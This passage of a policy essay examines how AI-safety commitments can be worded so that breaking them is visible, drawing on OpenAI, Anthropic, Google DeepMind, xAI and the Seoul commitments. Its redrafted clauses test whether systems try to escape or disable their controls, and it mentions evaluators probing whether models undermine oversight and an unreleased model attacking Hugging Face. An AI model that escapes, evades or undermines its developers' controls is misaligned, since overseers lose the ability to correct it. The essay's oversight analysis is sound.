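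Hassabis and Musk did endorse the principle, but outsiders know much less about how far AI speeds up research at their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could escape its control. Google at least took part, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but xAI is not on the list of participants.

Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how much of their research is led by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. If Google DeepMind and xAI reported how much of their research is led by AI, outsiders could judge much better whether the principle already covers their systems. Reports on how well people oversee their agents would help outsiders judge whether their controls are "strict".

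## Writing a version that could be broken

A falsifiable commitment has to specify who, what, how much, when and on what evidence. It also has to say what triggers it, who judges whether it was kept, and how it can be amended. Without the last three, a company can say that the promise hasn't come into force yet, interpret it in its own favour, or rewrite it just before a release.

The table splits an invented promise by a company called Acme into these eight parts. The last column gives the excuse Acme could use if that part were missing.

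| Part | Acme's wording | Excuse if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named party | "Acme and every company it controls..." | "A subsidiary released the model." |
| Defined act | "...will run the 40 tests on this list..." | "Our engineers tried it out, and that's a test." |
| Trigger | "...before anyone outside Acme can use a new model..." | "This is only a preview." |
| Threshold | "...and will spend at least 30 days on them..." | "We tested it all afternoon." |
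| Date | "...starting on January 1, 2027." | "We'll start soon." |
| Published evidence | "Acme will publish the results on the day of release." | "We ran the tests, but the results are confidential." |
| Adjudicator | "A panel of three outsiders will decide complaints." | "We investigated ourselves and found that we complied." |
| Amendment rule | "Acme may change this promise only after 90 days' notice." | "We changed the policy last night." |

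Some of these parts are easy to include. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that its nonprofit would add a director within a year who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that is very critical of the company, accepts that this met the requirement about six weeks early. The site also objects to the terms themselves, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, but nobody disputes that OpenAI kept the agreement.

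The same deal has an amendment rule. OpenAI must give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan. Other results of the deal are much harder to check. For example, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized", but almost any conduct could fit that description.

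### Twenty per cent of what?

A promise can include a number and a time frame and still be almost impossible to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. *Compute* is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

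OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20% and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later put its real share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, a figure OpenAI disputes.

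This looks like a broken promise, but OpenAI has two possible defences. One concerns the schedule. A source told Kahn that the team never learned how to count the 20%, and suggested several ways to read it. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
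| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

A team that got one unit in its first year was far behind under the first two readings but exactly on schedule under the third. The four years end in July 2027, so under the third reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise.

The other defence is that OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of controlling such AI and said it expected "many teams to contribute", so work elsewhere in the company could count. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figure for that work.

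Better wording, such as "at least 5% in each of the next four years, for the Superalignment team", would have removed both defences. But outsiders still couldn't have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise, because only OpenAI knew how it divided its chips. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power and was removing it.

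OpenAI could have published a quarterly table of the chip-hours each research area had used. Competitors would have learned something about its plans, which is a real drawback. But without such a table, the public learned about the shortfall only because people took a personal risk to talk to a journalist.

### The clause about helping a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter pairs a number with conditions that nobody has defined. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger "might be" that the project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

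"Better than even" means more than 50%, but the Charter doesn't specify whose estimate counts. If OpenAI's staff put a rival's chances at 40% and outside forecasters put them at 60%, each group could claim that the text supports its view. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it would have a strong incentive to say no. Dario Amodei, who has said that he pushed for this clause when he worked at OpenAI, now runs a competitor that might one day ask OpenAI to honour it.

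It is hard to tell whether the promise still stands. As part of the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general required OpenAI's new for-profit company to adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment to the clause, but pointed out that the clause is not legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (2026), a new set of principles that left out the clause. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to "collaborate" with others, including "other AGI efforts", to solve serious safety problems before going further. Collaborating with a rival is a much smaller concession than ceasing to compete and helping it win. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, with the clause intact.

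The promise probably still stands on paper, though I wouldn't advise a rival to rely on it. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't mention the clause in his post or say whether the new principles replace the Charter. A proper amendment rule would have required OpenAI to say publicly whether it was keeping or withdrawing the clause.

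### What the biologists did in 1975

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 wrote rules that a laboratory could visibly break. Paul Berg and four other organisers published them that year in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment. Here are some of the classes, in simplified form:

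| Experiment | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal containment |
| Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Low containment and the safest available host |
| Putting random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Moderate containment and a host that grows poorly outside the laboratory |
| Copying genes from highly dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | Do not do it yet |
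| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product | Do not do it yet |

Each level came with a description. Moderate containment included gloves, safety cabinets, filters on vacuum lines, and lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside, so that air would flow in. A visitor could check all of these without deciding whether the laboratory was "strict".

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set similar limits in its 1976 guidelines and made them a condition of funding. As evidence on the risks improved, it relaxed the limits in stages, after publishing proposed changes for comment. The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money, which was a serious gap once biotechnology became an industry.

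Precise rules didn't prevent every dispute about wording. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to copy the insulin gene using a *plasmid*, a small loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. The team used the plasmid before the NIH had certified it. An NIH committee had already approved it, and the researchers said they had misunderstood the difference between "approved" and "certified". They destroyed the bacteria they had made. Nicholas Wade described the case in *Science* that September. The NIH does not appear to have punished anyone.

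A later breach did lead to a penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by adding genes to their bone marrow cells. He used recombinant DNA without the approval he needed from his university. The *Los Angeles Times* made the experiments public that October. The NIH concluded that he had broken both its recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on research with human subjects. He lost two grants, as Marjorie Sun reported in *Science* in December 1981 in *Cline Loses Two NIH Grants*.

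The rules required a particular committee's approval, which Cline didn't have, so nobody had to prove that his experiments were dangerous. The NIH could also withdraw his funding, whereas the Future of Life Institute has never funded Google DeepMind's research.

AI developers can't copy the biologists' table directly. A biologist knows before starting whether the DNA comes from a frog or a dangerous germ. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so their rules have to depend partly on test results.

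### Race avoidance, redrafted

Here is a version of the race avoidance principle with all eight parts, as someone might have written it in January 2017. The details in italics are illustrative. For example, there is no evidence that 30 days of testing is the right amount.

> 1. I sign for the organisation named beside my signature and for any other AI developer I later lead.
> 2. By *January 1, 2018*, these organisations will jointly publish a list of safety tests with a pass mark for each.
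> 3. Before releasing a new model, an organisation will spend at least *30 days* testing the final version. It will run every test on the list and release the model only if the model passes them all.
> 4. On the day of release, the organisation will publish the test dates and results.
> 5. Once a year, it will show its test records to an independent reviewer, who will publish a summary.
> 6. *Three* judges appointed by the *US National Academy of Sciences* will rule on any complaint within *60 days* and publish their reasons.
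> 7. The organisations may change this commitment or the list after *90 days'* public notice. A change that weakens either will not apply to a model already in training.

Clause 1 would have covered DeepMind through Hassabis, and xAI through Musk, who founded it six years later. Clause 2 gives "actively cooperate" a definite meaning by requiring the organisations to publish a joint list by the date.

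An organisation that releases a model after 12 days of testing breaks this commitment, even if the model proves harmless. If it tests for 30 days, passes every test and publishes the results on the day of release, it has kept the commitment, even if the model later causes a disaster the tests could not have predicted.

The obvious way around it is to avoid a "release". A company could let anyone on the internet use its model after 12 days, call it "experimental", and say that the real release will come later. Google used a similar label for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A definition closes this gap:

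> A model counts as released as soon as anyone outside the organisation can use it, other than up to *500* testers under contract. This applies whatever the organisation calls the release.

The definition would delay useful small trials. A company that wants 2,000 doctors to try a medical model and report its mistakes would first have to finish the full 30 days of testing, although the trial might be the best way to find those mistakes. A higher limit would help, but a company could then call its first 10,000 customers "testers". The definition also gives developers a reason to keep powerful models inside the company for longer, because the commitment doesn't restrict them there.

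The phrase "new model" would probably cause trouble next, because a company could call a much more capable system an update. Drafters won't anticipate every such trick, which is a good reason to have judges.

### Self-improvement, redrafted

The self-improvement principle needs a trigger that doesn't depend on what the designers intended or how people interpret "recursively". This version uses the share of a company's training code that AI writes. This measure is crude, because AI can also contribute ideas and a lot of code is trivial, but a company can calculate it.

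> 1. I sign for the same organisations as under the race avoidance commitment.
> 2. This commitment applies to an organisation from the first quarter in which AI writes more than *25%* of the new code the organisation uses to train its models. It also applies as soon as one of its AI systems can start copies of itself without a person's approval.
> 3. For *30 days* after it finishes training a new system, the organisation will keep that system out of research on making AI more capable. During this time, an outside team will test whether the system tries to escape or to disable its controls.
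> 4. If the team finds such an attempt, the organisation will extend the wait until the judges agree that it has fixed the cause.
> 5. The organisation will record everything the system does on its computers. At any hour, someone on duty will be able to shut down every copy within *10 minutes*.
> 6. Within *15 days* of the end of each quarter, the organisation will publish the share of its training code that AI wrote, the dates of each wait, and every failure to record or shut down a system.
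> 7. The reviewer, the judges and the rule for changes are the same as under the race avoidance commitment.

Suppose a company that is behind a competitor lets its newest system write training code for the next one on day 9. The company has broken clause 3, even if the code is excellent and nothing goes wrong. A company that waits until day 31, gets a clean result from the outside team and meets the requirements for records, shutdowns and reports has kept the commitment.

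A cleverer company would never finish training. It could keep making small improvements to the system, describe every version as "still in training", and let its researchers use them all. The clock in clause 3 would never start. An extra sentence deals with this:

> The wait applies to any version, finished or not, that scores more than *5%* higher on the shared tests than the last version to complete a wait.

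This fix has serious drawbacks. Developers routinely use half-trained versions of a model to see whether the training is working, so the judges would have to separate such checks from research on new capabilities. A company whose models improved by more than 5% every month would also always do its research with a model at least a month out of date. If its competitors hadn't signed, it might fall behind them and eventually drop the commitment.

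### How someone would check

Both redrafts rely on an independent reviewer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a review could work for a company's own safety framework. A *compliance review* examines whether the company follows its framework. It differs from an *adequacy review*, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to deal with the risks.

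A thorough compliance review of the race avoidance redraft might go like this:

1. The company hires reviewers, perhaps an accounting firm that knows how to audit and a group of AI specialists who know what to look for.
2. The reviewers turn each clause into *controls*, which are specific measures that someone can check. For clause 3, one control might be that the test log covers at least 30 days. Another might be that the company tested the same version it released.
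3. They gather evidence for each control from policies, internal reports, interviews with staff, and the company's computer systems.
4. They report failures to the board and publish a summary.
5. The company delays certain actions, such as its next release, until it has fixed the most important failures.

Step 2 shows why wording matters even when a reviewer has complete access. A reviewer can turn "30 days" into a control without changing what it requires. To turn "strict safety and control measures" into one, the reviewer would have to decide what the measures should be, and the company could fairly object that it never agreed to them. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House commitments, and advise drafters to specify what evidence would be enough.

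Homewood and colleagues also describe a minimal version, in which an accounting firm reads documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would tell outsiders almost nothing about the company's conduct. The full version costs more in fees and staff time and creates a security risk, because reviewers see sensitive information. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also be less frank in what they write if they know a reviewer will read it.

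But the benefit could be large when companies are racing each other. A company has less reason to skip its tests if a trusted reviewer confirms that a competitor is still doing its own.

OpenAI has recently started to give outsiders more access. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

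Critics soon said this was less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and its choice of assessors but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

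Mowshowitz is right about the pilot as it stands, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission. But Altman's promise apparently had no date, so OpenAI can describe the pilot as a first step towards keeping it. A better promise would have been "By December 1, evaluators will be able to read every internal document and message that a research engineer can read."

These assessments also mostly examine models, tests and safeguards rather than whether OpenAI follows its framework, so they aren't quite compliance reviews. But they do cover risks from unreleased models, which the race avoidance redraft misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A company could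 follow every clause of that redraft, have a reviewer confirm it, and still let an unreleased model attack someone.

Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will know if OpenAI kept it away from something important. That term would be worth copying into any review.

### Who would still have signed?

No one can know how the Asilomar participants would have voted on these redrafts, so the estimates here are conjecture, based on what each clause would have required someone signing in 2017 to give up.

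| Part of the redrafts | Signatures lost among heads of laboratories | Signatures lost among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Signing for an organisation | Many | Few |
| A joint list of tests | Some | Few |
| At least 30 days of testing | Many | Some |
| Results published on the day of release | Some | Few |
| Outside judges | Most | Some |
| 90 days' notice of changes | Some | Few |
| A 30-day wait for AI that helps build its successor | Few | Few |

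The judges would probably have been the hardest part to accept, because a laboratory would have given outsiders power over its releases and received only a promise from some of its competitors in return. Signing for an organisation would also have been difficult. Google owned DeepMind, so Hassabis would presumably have needed Google's permission, and company lawyers might have worried that an agreement between competitors about when to release products would break competition law.

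The 30 days would have had the same problem as the fixed delays in the invented vote. Academics might also have objected that a month made no sense for the small research models of 2017.

The wait for self-improving AI is by far the harsher rule today, but in 2017 it might have been easy to accept. AI wrote almost none of the code that laboratories used to train their models, so the trigger seemed remote, and people more readily accept a restriction that they don't expect to affect them for years. Some would have rejected the 25% trigger as arbitrary, and a few would have thought the whole clause was science fiction.

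As a rough guess, half of the participants might have approved the race avoidance redraft and two thirds the one on self-improvement, so both would have failed under the 90% rule. The signatures lost would have been those of the people who run laboratories. The total might not have fallen much, because most signatories don't work in AI and would have had nothing to lose.

A much shorter commitment might have kept most of the signatories: "On the day that anyone outside our organisation can use a new model, we will publish the results of our safety tests." It has no judges, minimum period or pass mark, and a laboratory could keep it by publishing terrible results. It would have required little of a laboratory in 2017, but Google and xAI would both have broken it in 2025.

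## Whether precise wording changes what signatories do

The best-known signatories of the Asilomar principles would probably not have signed the precise redrafts. Losing them would be justified only if precise wording changes what people do, and perhaps it doesn't. People may be precise mainly about things they already intend to do. If so, a precise text that laboratory heads were willing to sign would have committed them only to their existing plans.

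The ideal experiment would randomly assign firm wording to half of a set of equally hard promises and loose wording to the other half, then check which ones people kept. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI companies, but a United Nations text accidentally created fairly similar conditions.

### Three days in Paris

The Paris Principles of 1991 describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, a public agency that monitors how the government treats people. The UN General Assembly endorsed them two years later in a non-binding resolution. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, listed 22 safeguards that help such an agency do its job, and checked which ones 107 countries included when they set up their agencies.

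The Paris Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly, in precise wording without options or conditions. They recommend nine loosely, often with the word "may", and don't mention the other five.

Diplomats usually weaken the wording of whatever their governments dislike, so the firmly worded promises tend to be the easy ones. They had little chance to do this in Paris. About 50 people met for three days, few of them represented governments, and hardly anyone expected a document. Four participants drafted one behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The drafters knew little about Latin American agencies (one person close to the talks recalled that they "didn't have Google"), so they worded several of those agencies' safeguards loosely or left them out.

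Linos and Pegram checked whether the firmly worded safeguards were easier to introduce regardless of their wording. Experts rated the firmly and loosely worded ones almost equally hard to introduce, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. Agencies that existed before the meeting had 63% of the firmly worded safeguards and 64% of the loosely worded ones. The experts considered the firmly worded ones somewhat more important, but they answered about two decades after the meeting, when the Paris Principles could have influenced their opinions.

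The table gives the estimated chance that an agency had a given safeguard, depending on whether its country set up the agency before or after the Paris meeting.

| Wording in the Paris Principles | Democracies, before | Democracies, after | Authoritarian states, before | Authoritarian states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65% | 76% | 65% | 81% |
| Loose | 65% | 64% | 64% | 44% |

Authoritarian governments adopted more of the firmly recommended safeguards and fewer of the loosely recommended ones. This comparison is shaky because the countries before and after are different, and only 30 of them were authoritarian. Comparing safeguards within the agencies set up after Paris is more secure, and the result also favours firm wording. In those agencies, a loosely recommended safeguard was no more common than one the text didn't mention.

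Loose wording may even have done some harm. A government that wants a good reputation but a weak watchdog can adopt everything the text firmly requires and cite the text to justify leaving out the rest. Chile did something like this in 2009. Nearly all the older agencies in the study could hear complaints from individuals, but a Chilean minister argued that the Paris Principles didn't make this power indispensable. Chile left it out, even though a UN representative objected that its agency would be the only one of its kind in Latin America without it.

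A company that wants a reputation for safety but finds safety expensive could run every test that its commitments specify and save money on the tests they leave to its judgement. One precise clause in an otherwise vague list might therefore lead the company to put less effort into the other clauses.

Applying the study to AI companies calls for caution for two reasons. It measured what governments wrote into their agencies' rules, but a government can grant a power on paper and then obstruct anyone who uses it. An AI company can also edit its own safety framework at any time, which governments couldn't do with the Paris Principles. Linos and Pegram expect their finding about firm terms to hold more widely than their finding about loose ones.

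### Vague advice to doctors

Doctors have much less reason than an authoritarian government to dodge their instructions, but they also follow vague ones less often than clear ones. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) compared 12,880 decisions by 61 family doctors in the Netherlands, recorded by the doctors over three months, with 47 recommendations from ten national guidelines. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of cases and vague ones in 36%.

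That is a big gap, but the recommendations differed in more than wording. Doctors also followed controversial advice in only 35% of cases, and advice that required them to change their routines in only 44%. Vagueness seemed to matter mostly independently of these two features, but all three together explained only 17% of the variation in how often doctors complied. Grol and colleagues don't claim that vagueness caused the difference, and they admit that some recommendations probably described what doctors were already prepared to do.

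As with the White House commitments, the figure for vague advice depends on how generous the scoring was. The four assessors who classified the recommendations also had trouble agreeing, with an average kappa of 0.46.

Few other studies have tested this. *Attributes of clinical guidelines and association with uptake*, a systematic review, found nine studies that tested whether the perceived features of a guideline affected its use, and 119 that discussed the subject without testing it.

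The Dutch result probably applies best to people inside a company who want to do the right thing. An engineer who has to apply "strict" controls needs to know which controls, and a clear list would help. The result is much weaker evidence about what the company's leaders would do if following the list meant losing their lead over a competitor.

### The Seoul deadline

At least one set of promises by AI companies mixes firm and loose wording in a single document. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

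*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 companies missed the deadline and still had no published framework in December 2025, long afterwards. That count was six months old when they presented the paper in June 2026, so one of the eight may have published a framework since.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are arguable, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient reader might accept one of these as a framework, so even this clause has borderline cases. But a company that published nothing broke the promise on any reading, and outsiders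 could establish that without access to its records.

MiniMax and 01.AI had little time before the summit deadline. On February 7, three days before the summit, MLex (2025) reported that the British government had just added more Chinese companies to its list. The short notice is a fair excuse for missing the deadline, but not for publishing nothing by the end of the year. Zhipu had almost nine months before the summit because it had agreed in Seoul.

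Most of the other Seoul clauses are much harder to break. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. For example, companies must assess risks before releasing a model, but they must do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They must also "implement current best practices" and give their safety staff "sufficient resources". If a company tested a model only after training, an outsider who objected would first have to show that earlier tests were appropriate, and the text leaves that judgment to the company.

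Under the Seoul text, companies must also define thresholds for intolerable risk in their frameworks, and "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But SaferAI found that none of the 12 published frameworks adequately defined how much risk the company would accept. So most companies produced the framework, which the text required by a certain date, but did badly on the vaguer requirement for its contents.

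The same thing happened with the Paris Principles, but here there is a simpler explanation. Publishing a document is much easier than deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept and defending that decision in public. Companies might have split the same way even if both clauses had been equally precise.

### Rewriting the precise parts

A company can also deal with an inconvenient precise promise by changing it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the frameworks from Google DeepMind and xAI, which both revised them in 2025:

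| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
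| xAI | Commits to outside tests of its safeguards | No such commitment |

Replacing "would" with "may" moved xAI's promises from the group that governments followed after Paris to the group they ignored.

The "e.g." made Google DeepMind's "2x" an example rather than a firm threshold. Removing the baseline dates probably matters more. Suppose AI had improved by 10 points a year on some scale from 2020 to 2024, then by 16 points in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate, which exceeds the old example of 2x. But it is only about 1.4 times the 2025 rate, and 2025 could now count as historical too. If the company may choose which years count as "historical", progress can keep accelerating without ever looking substantial.

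Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much that model would add to the risk from competitors' models. This is reasonable for one release, because holding back a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already on sale, but small increases can compound over repeated releases. If companies take turns releasing models that are each 10% riskier than the riskiest on the market, the risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it was.

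Other companies have used similar comparisons. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Before 2026, Anthropic stated in its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was already creating the same risk without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. That commitment had set its policy apart since 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems. A developer that stops while its competitors continue bears the whole burden, and the danger arises anyway.

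The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve, but they must "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker passages in the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks. Google DeepMind did announce its new version publicly, and presented it as a stronger framework that also covered harmful manipulation, but that doesn't explain why it removed the dates. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it removed its best-known promise, so it followed this clause better than the other two did when they made smaller edits.

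Another Seoul clause is more awkward for Anthropic. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped, yet the company is still listed as a signatory. Its best defence is that each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on any "relevant risk factors", which could include what competitors are doing. A critic could answer that a threshold does little to limit risk if it rises whenever a competitor is reckless.

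### The case for flexibility

Companies have good reasons to want room to change their minds. They wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew much about how to measure dangerous capabilities, so some were bound to be wrong. Few people would call it a betrayal that biologists loosened their rules of the 1970s as evidence on the risks improved.

Competition gives companies another reason to avoid fixed thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A looser public text doesn't prove that a company has become less careful in practice, because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it might simplify what it publishes while improving what it does.

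METR's policy director, however, called Anthropic's change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without binary thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever reaching a point where anyone has to stop. He was criticising the situation at least as much as the company. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but everyone else may still be worse off now that nobody has promised to pause.

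Scientific uncertainty is a decent reason to avoid a numerical threshold for something that nobody can measure well. But it doesn't explain why xAI changed its wording on notifying law enforcement, from a promise in February 2025 to do so immediately to a statement in August that it "may".

### Cause or selection

Suppose companies make 100 promises. Half are easy, and companies keep 90% of those however they word them. The other half are hard, and companies keep 30% of those, again whatever the wording. Companies prefer to be precise about the easy ones:

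| Wording | Easy promises | Hard promises | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 40 | 10 | 36 + 3 = 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Vague | 10 | 40 | 9 + 12 = 21 of 50 (42%) |

Companies keep precise promises 36 percentage points more often than vague ones, even though the wording has no effect. The gap among the Dutch doctors was 31 points, so selection of this kind could produce a gap that large, although the doctors' results suggest that it doesn't account for all of it.

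Selection explains some of the Seoul results too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit, so the deadline required nothing new of them. The other 17 companies still had to publish one, and nine had done so by December 2025.

The timing suggests that the deadline affected some of the nine. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks between February 3 and February 10, 2025. They might have written them eventually anyway, but it's unlikely that four companies would have independently picked the same eight days. xAI published only a draft, which is consistent with its main concern being to meet the deadline.

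A precise threshold also seems to have led a company to do something more expensive than publish a document. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and misuse because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. A vague promise to take "appropriate" care would have made it easier to wait for firmer evidence. But about a week before the launch, Anthropic had changed what the threshold required, narrowing which insiders the protections had to stop.

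That points to a form of selection that didn't affect the Paris study. A government that disliked a firm recommendation in 1995 had to follow it or visibly ignore it. An AI company can remove a promise from its own framework when keeping it becomes burdensome, so the precise promises that survive will tend to be the ones the company still wants to keep. The study is therefore a better guide to joint texts such as the Seoul commitments, which no single signatory can edit, than to company frameworks.

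Companies sometimes act without having promised to. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause, so that commitment can't have caused the delay. Its leaders presumably thought the delay was worth the lost time, and they might have thought so under either version of the policy.

Precise wording probably does change conduct when keeping the promise is less of a burden than the embarrassment of being seen to break it. That is true of publishing a framework for a large company, but halting development while competitors continue is almost certainly too great a burden, and no wording will do much to change that unless the competitors are bound too.

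### What a rewrite gives away

The wording of the Asilomar principles hasn't changed since 2017, but a signatory's idea of "strict" may have changed a great deal. A laboratory could require 90 days of isolation for a dangerous model one year and nine days the next, and call both strict. It wouldn't have to amend any text or announce the change, and outsiders would have no way to notice it.

A company that wants to do something its precise policy forbids has to change the policy or break it, and a change leaves evidence. Critics can compare the two versions, ask why a number disappeared, and check what the company was about to release. They could do that with the edit Anthropic made before launching Claude Opus 4. Suspicious timing gives people a reason to ask about the company's motive, but it doesn't prove the motive was bad, since staff are also most likely to discover a badly written rule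 while preparing for a launch.

Readers can tell how a commitment has changed only if the old text remains available. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* includes a list of changes, which *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces. The list shows that the company revised its threshold for automated AI research on June 8, 2026, and again on July 24. The second revision brought the threshold into line with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But when *Silent Revision* collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosted them. Readers of the list could see that the threshold had changed, but not whether it had become easier or harder to reach.

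Outsiders can keep their own copies of company policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone can trace how the policy's thresholds developed. Four date from the policy's first 20 months, up to May 2025, and the other five from 2026. Frequent revision may mean that Anthropic is learning quickly, but it also makes it harder to say what the company has promised at a given time. SB 53 now helps a little, because it requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks.

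Rewriting promises can also make a company look more reliable than it is. In the invented example, companies broke seven of their ten hard, precise promises. If they had withdrawn those seven just before breaking them, they would have kept 39 of the remaining 43, and their record would have risen from 78% to 91% with no change in what they did. Anyone who scores commitments should therefore count withdrawn promises separately from kept ones. Anthropic's pause commitment and xAI's promise of outside tests both count as withdrawn.
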